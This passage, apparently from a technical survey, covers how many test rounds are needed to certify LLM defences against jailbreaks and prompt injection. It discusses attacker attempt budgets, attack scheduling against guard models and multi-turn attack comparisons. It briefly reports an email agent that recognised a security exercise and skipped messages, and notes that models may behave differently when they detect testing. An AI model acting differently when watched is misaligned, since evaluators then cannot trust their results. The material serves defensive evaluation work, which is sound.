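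The formula can still help with planning if the evaluator works through several scenarios for the attack success rates. In the most favourable one, where no attack ever succeeds, the bound for 30 attacks is still about 1,550 rounds at γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. A team limited to 1,000 rounds therefore knows before it starts that it must shorten the list, raise the threshold or accept a larger δ. A team with 30,000 rounds can expect the box rule to finish if the rates are near 0.01, but it will almost certainly not finish if they are near 0.04. The team should decide beforehand what to report in that case. If the rounds run out before the stopping rule is satisfied, the result is neither a pass nor a fail, and the evaluator can publish only the confidence interval reached for each attack.

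## Rare failures and attackers who try many times

The examples so far use thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10 for convenience. If an attack succeeds in 5% of rounds, an attacker who makes 14 independent attempts will more likely than not succeed at least once. The acceptable rate per attempt therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. For a defence that faces thousands of attempts, the rate must be so low that most practical tests of a good defence will contain no successful attacks.

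### What a clean sheet rules out

A clean sheet is a test in which no attack succeeded. If an attack has success rate p and the rounds are independent, the probability of n rounds without a success is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean sheet excludes the rate p, with error probability δ, once

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, excluding a failure rate of 5% takes 59 clean rounds, excluding 1% takes 299, and excluding 0.1% takes 2,995. When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is nearly p, and ln 20 is nearly 3, so n clean rounds exclude rates above about 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three and use it when a small trial shows no side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact formula because it works for any δ.

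Each clean round contributes −ln(1 − p) of evidence against the rate p, the same quantity that sets the characteristic time for an attack that never succeeds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for tests that are sure to pass a defence that never fails. For one attack and a threshold of 5%, the bound is 58.4 rounds on average. The clean-sheet rule takes 59, so it can't be improved except by rounding. The box rule, which allows for checking after every round and for some successes, would need about 340 clean rounds. For a list of 30 attacks, the clean-sheet rule takes 59 rounds per attack, or 1,770 in all, and δ need not be divided by 30, for the reason given in the previous section.

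Good defences often fail a test that allows no successful attacks. If a defence's true attack success rate is a fraction f of the rate to be excluded, its probability of passing is about δ^f. At an error probability of δ = 0.05, a defence with half the excluded rate passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. An evaluator can decide beforehand to allow one success, which raises the number of rounds needed to exclude a 1% rate from 299 to 473. The defence with a tenth of the excluded rate then passes 92% of the time. Deciding this after seeing the first success would invalidate the error probability.

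A test with no harmful outputs also gives no lower limit above zero on the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard exact confidence interval starts at zero in this case, which is the usual one when failures are rare.

### Deriving the threshold from the number of attempts

Suppose attackers can make N independent attempts, and the deployer wants the probability of any success to stay at or below q. The probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the threshold is

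γ = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/N).

For N = 1,000 and q = 0.1, γ is about 0.000105, or one success in 9,500 attempts. Ruling out a success rate that high at δ = 0.05 takes about 28,400 rounds with no successful attack.

The general relation follows by substitution. Since −ln(1 − γ) equals −ln(1 − q)/N, the clean-sheet rule becomes

n / N = ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − q).

N has dropped out of the right-hand side, so the evaluator needs a fixed multiple of the attacker's attempts, however many those are.

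| Accepted chance of any success, q | Rounds per attacker's attempt, δ = 0.05 | Rounds per attacker's attempt, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.10 | 28.4 | 43.7 |
| 0.05 | 58.4 | 89.8 |
| 0.01 | 298 | 458 |

The ratio is the clean-sheet formula with q in place of p. The N attempts together form one large trial that succeeds with probability q, and the evaluator has to see enough of these large trials fail. If the evaluator runs only as many rounds as the attacker has attempts, a clean sheet at δ = 0.05 rules out only the possibility that the attacker succeeds with probability above 0.95.

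Which attempts count toward N depends on the harm. If one leaked answer does all the damage, N includes everyone's attempts over the life of the deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) argues that a deployment handling a million queries has to account for the one-in-a-million query. For a million attack attempts and q = 0.1, certification would require 28.4 million clean rounds.

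N and p must also use the same unit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries, which allows comparisons between campaigns of different sizes. But it counts a vulnerability only when an attack gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. An attacker who needs only one answer has an easier task, so this rate can't be combined directly with the number of queries that attacker makes.

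The failure rate must also be the rate for the case the attacker targets. If 99 of 100 cases never fail and the other fails in 1% of rounds, the average rate is 0.0001. That is below the threshold for 1,000 attempts, yet an attacker who makes all 1,000 attempts on the weak case will almost certainly succeed. Nguyen and colleagues similarly caution that the formula for repeated attempts may not hold for adaptive attacks or for requests of differing difficulty.

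Such low rates are common in practice. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most probable response, 1.6% of requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% had produced at least one. For Phi-4 the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%, and for Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%. Even when a request produced no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, that result certifies the model on that request only against an attacker with about 350 attempts, at q = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

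*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge that invited strangers to email an AI agent and trick it into revealing a secret. About 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails, and none succeeded. Willison (2026) reported 6,000 failed attempts by June, but warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through. If these had been independent rounds of one attack, they would exclude success rates above 0.05% and cover about 210 further attempts at q = 0.1. But the agent kept a memory, in which it noted that the volume of email suggested a security exercise, and it began skipping messages after a few hundred attacks. Most senders also tried only once, and Irarrázaval considers a patient attacker with 20 exchanges more dangerous. The result is therefore much weaker evidence of safety against a persistent expert than against the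 typical email from that crowd.

### Attacks that take several steps

Some harmful tasks require an AI agent to complete several steps in order, and the number of clean rounds needed then depends on what happens after a failed step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model a task as a chain of k milestones, each with its own success probability. The evaluator starts the agent from a prepared state at each milestone and records whether it gets past. In deployment, the agent has B attempts in total, and each try at a milestone uses one.

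If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass all k milestones in a row. If each milestone has the same small success probability p, the agent finishes within the budget B with probability about Bpᵏ. If it instead keeps the milestones it has passed, the probability is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!, which is far larger when B is large.

With four milestones, B = 1,000, a permitted completion probability of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the paper's certificates require 32 clean rounds in total if failure erases all progress, and 2,404 if the agent keeps its progress. Certifying against a single-step attack with the same budget required about 28,400. Fewer rounds are needed here because the success probabilities of the milestones multiply. If failure erases all progress, the evaluator only has to rule out success rates of around 10% at all four milestones together, since the chance of four such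 successes in a row is already about 1 in 10,000.

The paper applies this to a published evaluation in which two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. With a permitted completion probability of 0.01 and 97.5% confidence, those 40 failures certify up to 185 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The evaluation record does not show which reset rule applies.

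These small totals depend on strong assumptions. The agent must have no route around a milestone, and its success probability at each one must stay below the tested level whatever has happened before. A shared cause can break the second condition. Suppose every attempt succeeds in a fraction r of deployments and none succeeds in the rest. Testing each of two milestones from a fresh start would show a success rate of r. Multiplying those rates would give a probability of r² that both succeed, but the true probability is r. The evaluation does not test for shared causes or for whether prepared starting states are harder than those the agent reaches by itself.

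### The evidential ceiling

The clean-sheet rule limits how often a bad defence passes. It does not tell the evaluator how probable it is that the defence at hand is bad, which also depends on what was known before the test. Kaur addresses this by comparing two hypotheses: elevated risk, with success rate p, and acceptable risk, with the lower rate rp. A clean sheet of n rounds multiplies the odds of elevated risk by the likelihood ratio

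Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

Kaur's main example uses p = 0.001, r = 0.5 and n = 520, the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Λ is then 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still assign a 44% probability to elevated risk after a perfect result.

The evaluator needs about ln(1/τ) / (p(1 − r)) clean rounds to reduce the odds to at most τ times their starting value. With r = 0 and τ = δ, this is the clean-sheet rule for small p. With r = 0.5, the evaluator needs twice as many rounds as with r = 0, because a model that fails half as often as the elevated-risk model is harder to distinguish from it than one that never fails.

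Kaur derives τ from how bad each mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds of elevated risk are O, deployment is justified once Λ is at most τ = 1/(L × O). For L = 100 and even prior odds, τ is 0.01. The evaluator needs 915 clean rounds to reach that threshold at p = 0.01, but 92,097 at p = 0.0001.

The evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a budget of 100,000 approximately independent rounds, with r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, Kaur finds that even a perfect result on the full budget can't halve the odds of elevated risk if the rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

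Halving the odds is a weak standard for a deployment decision, so the practical boundary is higher. At τ = 0.01, the same formula puts it at about 9.2 × 10⁻⁵. This is slightly below the threshold of 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ worked out above for 1,000 attempts, so that threshold is only just within reach of 100,000 rounds.

Kaur also finds that a run with no failures can provide more evidence than a run with one. For 520 rounds and r = 0.5, this happens when p exceeds 0.00133. At p = 0.01, a run with no failures provides 3.78 bits of evidence and a run with one provides 2.77, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. Both results favour the safer hypothesis. The elevated-risk model would fail about five times in 520 rounds and the safer one between two and three times, so a single failure is closer to what the safer model would produce. Kaur notes that one failure counts against the model only when p is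 below about 0.0027.

### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight published suites, ranging from 250 to 2,100 items. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 rounds without a failure, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would show no failures on AdvBench 59.4% of the time, and none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73.1% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 rounds, more than any of the suites has.

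Comparing two models' failure rates takes more rounds than bounding one model's rate. To detect a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. An evaluator using AdvBench would detect that drop 22.6% of the time, and one using the largest suite would detect it 59.3% of the time.

Kaur's audit assumes failure rates rather than measuring them, so the suites differ only in size in these calculations. Two of the eight do not measure resistance to attack. The 250 prompts counted for XSTest are safe ones that test for excessive refusal, and SafetyBench, the largest suite, consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges both limits. The conclusion about size still holds, and the ratio derived earlier can be used to quantify it. At q = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a test with no failures on 520 prompts covers an attacker with 18 attempts, and one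 with no failures on 2,100 covers an attacker with 73, even if all prompts are equally difficult.

### A failed attack is evidence only if it would have worked on an unsafe model

An attack's success rate depends on the attack and the judge as well as on the model. Kaur therefore restates the argument with two rates: e₁, the probability that the testing procedure succeeds against an unsafe model, and e₀, the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. One unsuccessful run carries

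κ = |log₂((1 − e₁) / (1 − e₀))|

bits of evidence, which Kaur calls the procedure's discrimination.

If e₁ = 0.9 and e₀ = 0.1, one unsuccessful run gives 3.17 bits of evidence, which cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth. A fixed benchmark with p = 0.001 and r = 0.5 needs about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. If both rates are 0.9, an unsuccessful run gives no evidence, because the procedure fails equally often against safe and unsafe models. With rates of 0.9 and 0.85, five unsuccessful runs give 2.92 bits, less than a single run of the first procedure. Kaur chose all these pairs of e₁ and e₀ to illustrate how the formula behaves and did not measure them on any published attack.

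The 3.17 bits also refer to a whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Counting each prompt as a trial would overstate the evidence a hundredfold.

To measure e₁, an evaluator needs to try the procedure on a positive control, a model known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. Even a measured e₁ may overstate the target's rate if the target behaves differently when it detects a test. The other rate, e₀, is harder to measure because it requires a model already known to be acceptable.

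An evaluator who certifies only that one listed attack succeeds at a rate below γ needs no positive control, because the hypotheses are about that attack's success rate. The control becomes necessary when the evaluator treats that attack's failure as evidence about what other attackers could do.

### Does skilled search escape the limit?

Real red teams search for weaknesses, so they should find rare failures sooner than someone who repeats a fixed list of prompts. Suppose the evaluator's search succeeds at least g times as often per round as the attacker's attempts would. For small rates, the requirement becomes

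n ≈ ln(1/δ) / (gγ),

and the ratio n/N is divided by g. With g = 20, the 28,400 rounds in the main example fall to about 1,420.

The factor g can be very large. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them adversarial. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated rate of harmful answers from less than one in a million to 0.19, a factor of about 200,000. But g varies from request to request, and the saving in rounds is justified only if the evaluator has a reliable lower limit on g for the defence being tested. If a search finds no failures, that result alone doesn't show whether the search works well on this defence.

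The saving also disappears if the attacker can use the same search. N then counts searches, γ applies to the success rate of a search, and the evaluator again needs 28.4 rounds for each of the attacker's. Rewording a request takes no special skill, so an evaluator can rarely assume that attackers won't do it. Each round may also take more computing. The genetic search in the first example tried a median of 720 prompts per case, so it would save computing over single prompts only if g exceeded roughly 720.

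Importance sampling estimates the original failure rate without changing the request. Angell and colleagues shift a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then sample from this altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the real model's failure rate. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

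In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead train the altered model, changing its weights. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. In each event, a small model output a particular token, and these events were chosen because their true probabilities could be checked. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

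The variance of such an estimate shows where the gain comes from. With true rate μ and n samples, it is

(μ²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is now the failure rate of the altered model, and χ² measures how unevenly that model covers the different ways of failing. Ordinary sampling has r = μ and χ² = 0, so a useful estimate takes a multiple of 1/μ samples. A perfectly even alteration would need only a multiple of 1/r.

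But the samples may not reveal a large χ². Suppose a model can fail in two ways, one with probability 0.0001 and the other with probability 0.001. The alteration raises the first probability to 0.5 and lowers the second to 0.000001. Five hundred samples will almost certainly include failures of only the first kind, so the estimate will be near 0.0001 when the true total is 0.0011. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that observed weights cannot certify coverage of unobserved failures.

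No alteration avoids this problem entirely. The probabilities of all responses sum to one under both models, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely. If the failures are among those made less likely, ordinary sampling would find them faster. An evaluator can therefore replace p with the higher rate r in the clean-sheet formula only by assuming that the failures are among the responses the alteration makes more likely. Both methods also require access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack.

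Kaur states that the boundary would move if someone showed that, when failures are rare, adaptive methods need a number of rounds that grows more slowly than 1/p. Yang and colleagues have shown this for *estimating* how often an event occurs, provided their search can find it. Certifying that a defence has no other failures above the threshold still takes a number of rounds that grows like 1/p, unless the evaluator can justify an assumption about where those failures lie.

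## Dividing a limited number of rounds among cases

An attacker can concentrate on the weakest case, so an evaluator may want to determine separately for each case whether the attack's success rate is above or below γ. A benchmark can have hundreds of cases, and the simplest plan is to give each the same number of rounds.

In an example with 100 cases, one attack, γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the attack never succeeds on 90 cases, succeeds in 50% of rounds on nine, and succeeds in 4% on the last. The lower bound from the threshold test applies to each case separately, because moving any one rate across the threshold changes the correct set of verdicts. A case with success rate p therefore needs at least 2.65/d(p, γ) rounds on average.

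| True success rate | Cases | Rounds per case | Rounds in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 52 | 4,650 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 3 | 29 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 2,350 | 2,350 |

The total is about 7,030 rounds, and a third of them go to a single case. Settling every case with an equal division would take 2,350 rounds per case, or 235,000 in total. If the evaluator divides the 7,030 rounds equally, each case gets 70. That meets the bound for 99 cases and leaves the one near the threshold undecided, which may be tolerable if the evaluator reports it as undecided.

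Most published methods for allocating a limited number of rounds among many cases are designed for goals other than reaching a verdict on each case, and they divide the rounds differently.

### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many cases would fail if an attacker made N attempts on each. Its method, SABER, runs a smaller number n of rounds per case and extrapolates to N attempts.

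Forecasts extrapolated from each case's observed attack success rate tend to be too low. The calculation uses that rate to find the chance of at least one success in N attempts, then averages over the cases. A case with no successes in n rounds gets an estimated rate of zero, so it adds nothing to the average. If attacks succeeded at least once on 70% of cases in 100 rounds, the forecast can never exceed 70%, however large N is.

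SABER assumes instead that the success rates of the cases follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. It chooses the a and b that make the observed counts most likely. A case with success rate θ withstands N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N, and averaging this over the Beta distribution gives, for large N,

S(N) ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × N^(−a),

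where S(N) is the share of cases that have not yet failed and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The parameter a describes how thickly the cases cluster near a success rate of zero. When a is small, many cases are very hard to break and S(N) falls slowly. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small a means rapidly growing risk, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

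Dividing the formula at N by the formula at n removes the constant:

S(N) ≈ S(n) × (n/N)^a.

Solving for N gives the number of attempts per case at which a share τ of the cases will have failed:

N ≈ n × [S(n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/a).

Suppose 30% of cases remain unbroken after 100 rounds each and a is 0.4. The forecast is that 12% would remain unbroken after 1,000 rounds each, so 88% would be broken. Breaking 95% would take about 8,800 rounds each.

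Feng and colleagues tested the method on the 159 requests of the public benchmark HarmBench, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Using 100 rounds per case, they predicted the share of cases that would fail within 1,000 attempts. Their average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious forecast. In another test, they used 200 rounds per case to predict how many attempts it would take for 95% of cases to fail. They predicted 466 attempts for one combination, where the true number was 484. For two others, they predicted 382 where the true number was 320, and 197 where it was 223.

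These forecasts are good, and the method also reveals changes in the ranking of attacks that a single attempt per case would miss. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters and capitals succeeded less often on the first attempt than one that generates suffixes with a trained model. The random attack had overtaken the suffix attack by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had broken 93% of cases, compared with 75% for the suffix attack.

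SABER does best with an equal division, which wasted many rounds in the first example. When the number of rounds per case varied at random between 1 and 2n, the error rose. SABER aims to learn the shape of a whole distribution, and two rounds give little information about where a case lies in it. Feng and colleagues did not test deliberately giving more rounds to the informative cases.

### Why the forecast is not a certificate

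SABER does not bound the probability that a defence passes when it should fail. Its confidence interval accounts for sampling error in a, assuming the Beta distribution is correct. But 100 rounds without a success exclude only rates above about 3%, so the true rate could still be 1%, 0.01% or zero. These rates give very different results over 1,000 attempts, and the forecast depends on an assumed smooth curve to distinguish between them.

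The number of attempts is also very sensitive to a, because the formula uses 1/a as an exponent. In the example above, changing a from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the number from 8,800 to 3,600, and changing it to 0.3 raises it to 39,000. The published tests didn't extrapolate this far. The first experiment extrapolated by a factor of ten and the second by less than three. One prediction in the second, 197 attempts, was smaller than the 200 already run. Nine of the 12 forecasts of the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts were too low, by up to 6 percentage points, so the errors mostly made the defence look slightly better than it was.

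The curve can also have the wrong form. If a tenth of cases can never fail, the share of failed cases stops at 90%, but the formula still gives a finite number of attempts for reaching 95%. The error is more dangerous if failures accelerate. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, find that prompt injection can change the growth of attack success from polynomial, as SABER assumes, to exponential. An evaluator who fitted the curve to a weaker attack would then badly underestimate a stronger one.

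### Bounding the time to the first unsafe output

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) predict a number L for each prompt, without assuming any particular curve, such that the first unsafe response comes no earlier than the L-th with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Their experiments concern toxic completions of ordinary prompts, but the definition applies equally well to repeated attacks on a case.

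Many runs end before the model gives an unsafe response. These runs are censored, meaning we know that the first unsafe response would have come later, but not when. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and Davidov and colleagues borrow their methods, known as survival analysis.

The procedure begins with a model that predicts, from the text of a prompt, how many responses it will take to reach a given chance of an unsafe one. The predictions may be poor, so the evaluator checks them on a separate set of calibration prompts:

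1. For each calibration prompt, take a cautious prediction of how long the run must be to test the bound, and cap it at a fixed maximum M.
2. Draw lots, with a probability π that depends on the prompt, to decide whether to run the prompt at all. If it is chosen, sample responses until one is unsafe or the run reaches the planned length.
3. Count the prompts whose first unsafe response came before the predicted bound. Give each one a weight of 1/π, so that it also stands for similar prompts that the evaluator did not run.
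4. Lower all the bounds together until the weighted share of such errors is at most 10%.

The budget limits the expected total length of the planned runs. Suppose half the prompts need runs of 10 responses, half need runs of 1,000, and the budget allows an average of 50 per prompt. If every prompt got 50 responses, the runs in the second half would be too short to test a bound near 1,000, and each prompt in the first half would get 40 more responses than it needs.

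Davidov and colleagues compare their optimised rule with a simple one that gives each prompt the same *expected* number of responses where possible. The simple rule would run every short prompt and 5% of the long ones, using only 30 of the 50 responses budgeted per prompt. The optimised rule minimises the average weight, because large weights make the estimate erratic. As long as no probability reaches 1, it does this by making π inversely proportional to the square root of the run length. Here it would run 91% of the short prompts and 9.1% of the long ones, which uses the whole budget and lowers the average weight from 10.5 to about 6.

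Like the characteristic time, this rule assigns more rounds to cases that take longer to settle. But it relies on predictions made before the run. The evaluator cannot extend a run when its early responses look suspicious, because the proof requires the planned length to be independent of the outcomes once the prompt is known. Under this condition, the guarantee allows any dependence between successive attempts on the same prompt, including an attacker who learns during a conversation.

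The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the bound holds for a new prompt with probability at least

0.90 − √[(2W² + 5) × ln(1/δ)/n],

where n is now the number of calibration prompts and W is the largest possible weight. The second term can be substantial. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, as in the main experiment, and δ = 0.05, it is 3 percentage points if W = 1 and nearly 18 if W = 10. The guaranteed coverage, which is the share of new prompts for which the bound holds, is then only 72%.

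Measured coverage was much better than this worst case. The main experiment used 99,442 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and an automatic toxicity classifier to score outputs. The optimised rule's coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget tried, and its bounds became longer, and so more useful, as the budget grew. Bounds taken directly from the prediction model were too cautious, while a rule that ignored the prompt when setting run lengths gave invalid bounds at small budgets.

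The calibration budget excludes the responses used to train the prediction model. Training took 500 responses for each of about 49,700 prompts, or nearly 25 million of the roughly 30 million responses in the experiment. An evaluator with a few thousand rounds could not train such a model, but one who already had a model from earlier tests might reuse it, because poor predictions make the bounds less informative but still valid.

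### Coverage on average and coverage of each case

A 90% bound of this kind holds for nine in ten cases drawn like the calibration cases, but it does not give each case a 90% chance of being safe up to its bound. The bound might always hold on 90% of cases and always fail on the rest, and an attacker who could recognise the failing cases would defeat the defence every time.

This weaker claim needs far fewer rounds. Take the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, now all on one case, with an accepted 10% chance that any succeeds. To support the average claim at δ = 0.05, the evaluator can draw 29 cases at random and run 1,000 attempts on each, for a total of 29,000 rounds. If none fails, the chance that a new random case fails within 1,000 attempts is at most 10%, since 0.9^29 is below 0.05. Establishing the same limit for each of 100 particular cases requires about 28,400 clean rounds per case,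 or 2.84 million in all, and the evaluator must assume that attempts on the same case are independent.

The average claim is appropriate for ordinary users whose requests resemble the calibration set, but the evaluator needs the second claim when an attacker chooses the request.

Selecting cases by their bounds causes the same problem. Suppose a deployer relaxes monitoring on the 5% of prompts with the longest bounds. If the other prompts had an error rate of about 5.3%, every one of the selected bounds could be wrong and the overall error rate would still be 10%. Davidov and colleagues warn against this use, and also warn that the guarantee can fail if the mix of prompts changes after calibration.

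In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026), Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano address changing conditions by recalibrating after every task. They build on the bounds of Davidov and colleagues and on DAPRO, a method for dividing the budget dynamically in tests with many turns, from Feldman and Romano's *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026). Their method, PROBE, predicts an *upper* bound on the number of steps an AI agent will need to complete a task. It raises later bounds when one proves too low and lowers them when bounds hold too often. PROBE also randomly chooses which runs to continue, and weights the errors it observes by the reciprocal of their probability of being observed.

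In tests on software engineering and document retrieval, PROBE came closer to its 90% target than a simpler online method, which produced needlessly long bounds. The retrieval test covered 1,000 tasks, with an average budget of 25 steps per task. PROBE's formal guarantee again includes a deduction for uncertainty. If the probability of continuing a run can fall to 0.1, one term of that deduction is about 25 percentage points after 1,000 tasks at δ = 0.05.

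Maor Lotan and colleagues point out that the same mathematics could apply to the time until an agent does something unsafe. But for a safety claim, an evaluator wants a lower bound on how long the defence will hold. Recalibration also doesn't remove the problem of the weakest case, because the guarantee is an average over the stream of tasks. Lotan and colleagues caution against treating it as a complete certificate of safety.

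### Finding a success quickly

Red teams often have the more immediate goal of breaking as many cases as possible with a few attempts on each. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies this with a fixed library of 30 published attacks and 100 harmful requests. A scheduler orders the attacks for each request, and the evaluator tries them until one succeeds or five have failed.

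The simplest scheduler always tries the attacks in the same order, based on how often each succeeded on 50 other requests. A second scheduler asks a language model to adjust the order after reading the request and short descriptions of the attacks. A third uses Thompson Sampling to learn from the results on earlier requests, and a fourth combines the language model's advice with those results. The next table shows the share of requests on which each scheduler broke GPT-5.2 within five attempts, with and without LlamaGuard, a guard model.

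| Information used by the scheduler | No added guard | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 77.0% | 19.0% |
| Past rates and language model's advice | 79.0% | 28.0% |
| Past rates and results so far | 77.6% | 25.4% |
| All three | 79.8% | 34.6% |

Without LlamaGuard, past success rates were a good guide to which attacks to try first, and the other information added little. Trying attacks in random order broke only 19% of requests, so the ranking helped a great deal. Adding LlamaGuard made that ranking obsolete. The attack ranked first fell out of the top ten, and the one ranked seventh became the best.

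This changes the estimate of how much the guard helps. LlamaGuard appears to cut the attack success rate by 58 percentage points with the fixed order, but by 45 points with the best scheduler. The extra 13 points of apparent protection came from the evaluator trying the wrong attacks first.

Even 34.6% is a lower limit on what the library can do, because when all five attempts on a request fail, 25 attacks remain untried and the other five have had only one round each. The whole test uses at most 500 rounds. Ruling out a 5% success rate for every pairing of an attack with a request would take 59 rounds without a success on each of 3,000 pairings, or 177,000 rounds in all.

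Finding successful attacks and passing a defence call for opposite allocations of rounds. Like Thompson Sampling in the threshold test, a scheduler looking for successes collects the least evidence about the attacks that seem weak, which the evaluator must still clear before passing the defence. Stopping at the first success also distorts the measured success rates, because later attacks are tried only on the requests that withstood earlier ones and so look worse than they would on the full set. An evaluator who wants both kinds of result can first use a scheduler to look for quick failures and, if it finds none, begin a separate test with its own stopping rule.

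### How the budget changes the ranking of attacks

The number of attempts inside an attack matters as much as the number of rounds spent on it. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks. It first ran each attack with the settings from that attack's original paper and up to 50 interactions with the target model. It then limited all five to ten interactions, with no restarts and at most three retries per turn. A further comparison kept the smaller budget but counted a success only if three judges agreed. The results on GPT-5, over 159 requests, were as follows.

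| Attack | Up to 50 interactions | Up to 10 | Up to 10, three judges agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack has the highest success rate with the large budget but loses almost half of its successes with the small one. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to an attack's dependence on backtracking or restarting. Foot-In-The-Door gains little from the extra interactions and ranks first with the small budget, but it ranks last when all three judges must agree. Crescendo has the lowest rate in the first column and the second highest in the third.

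Chain of Attack with 50 interactions and Chain of Attack with 10 are therefore different attacks and need separate columns in the payoff matrix. A certificate for the 10-interaction attack does not cover an attacker who can use 50.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues point out in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) that attack strategies can differ by orders of magnitude in how much computation they use, so a success rate at a fixed number of queries can obscure how hard a model is to break. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives the example of one attack that optimises a prompt for 500 steps and another that rewrites it once, and proposes a success rate with a discount for each step.

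The best allocation for a certificate also depends on how many prompts each attack uses per round. Passing a defence still takes the same number of rounds on each attack, however many prompts those rounds use. But if a round with attack a uses c_a prompts, an evaluator who wants to fail a defence should use the attack that gives the most information per prompt, d(p_a, γ)/c_a, which may not be the strongest. Suppose one attack succeeds in 40% of rounds and uses 720 prompts per round, while another succeeds in 20% and uses 24. With γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 3,400 prompts for the stronger attack and about 450 for the weaker one.

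## Choosing the best of several defences

A developer with several candidate defences can usually deploy only one. Deployment is then the first move of a two-move game in which attackers move second, so the natural choice is the maximin defence, the one with the best worst-case performance.

The example in this section has three defences and four attacks, with invented probabilities that the defence holds.

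| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Defence A is the maximin defence because its lowest entry is 0.90, while the lowest entries of the other two are 0.80 and 0.60. An evaluator who can't see the entries has to identify the maximin defence from the results of attack rounds.

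### Why ranking every defence's attacks wastes rounds

Choosing a defence by finding the worst attack against each one and then comparing those worst cases can be very inefficient. Wang and Scarlett (2021) show this in *Max-Min Grouped Bandits*, which studies the general problem of finding the group whose worst member is best. In their example, the two worst members of a clearly inferior group have means of 0.01 and 0.00999. Telling those two apart takes a huge number of samples and doesn't help identify the best group.

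To reject defence B in favour of defence A, the evaluator needs only one attack, not necessarily B's worst, that B withstands less often than A withstands its own worst attack. The evaluator also needs evidence of how A performs against every attack, since any of them might bring A's worst-case performance below B's.

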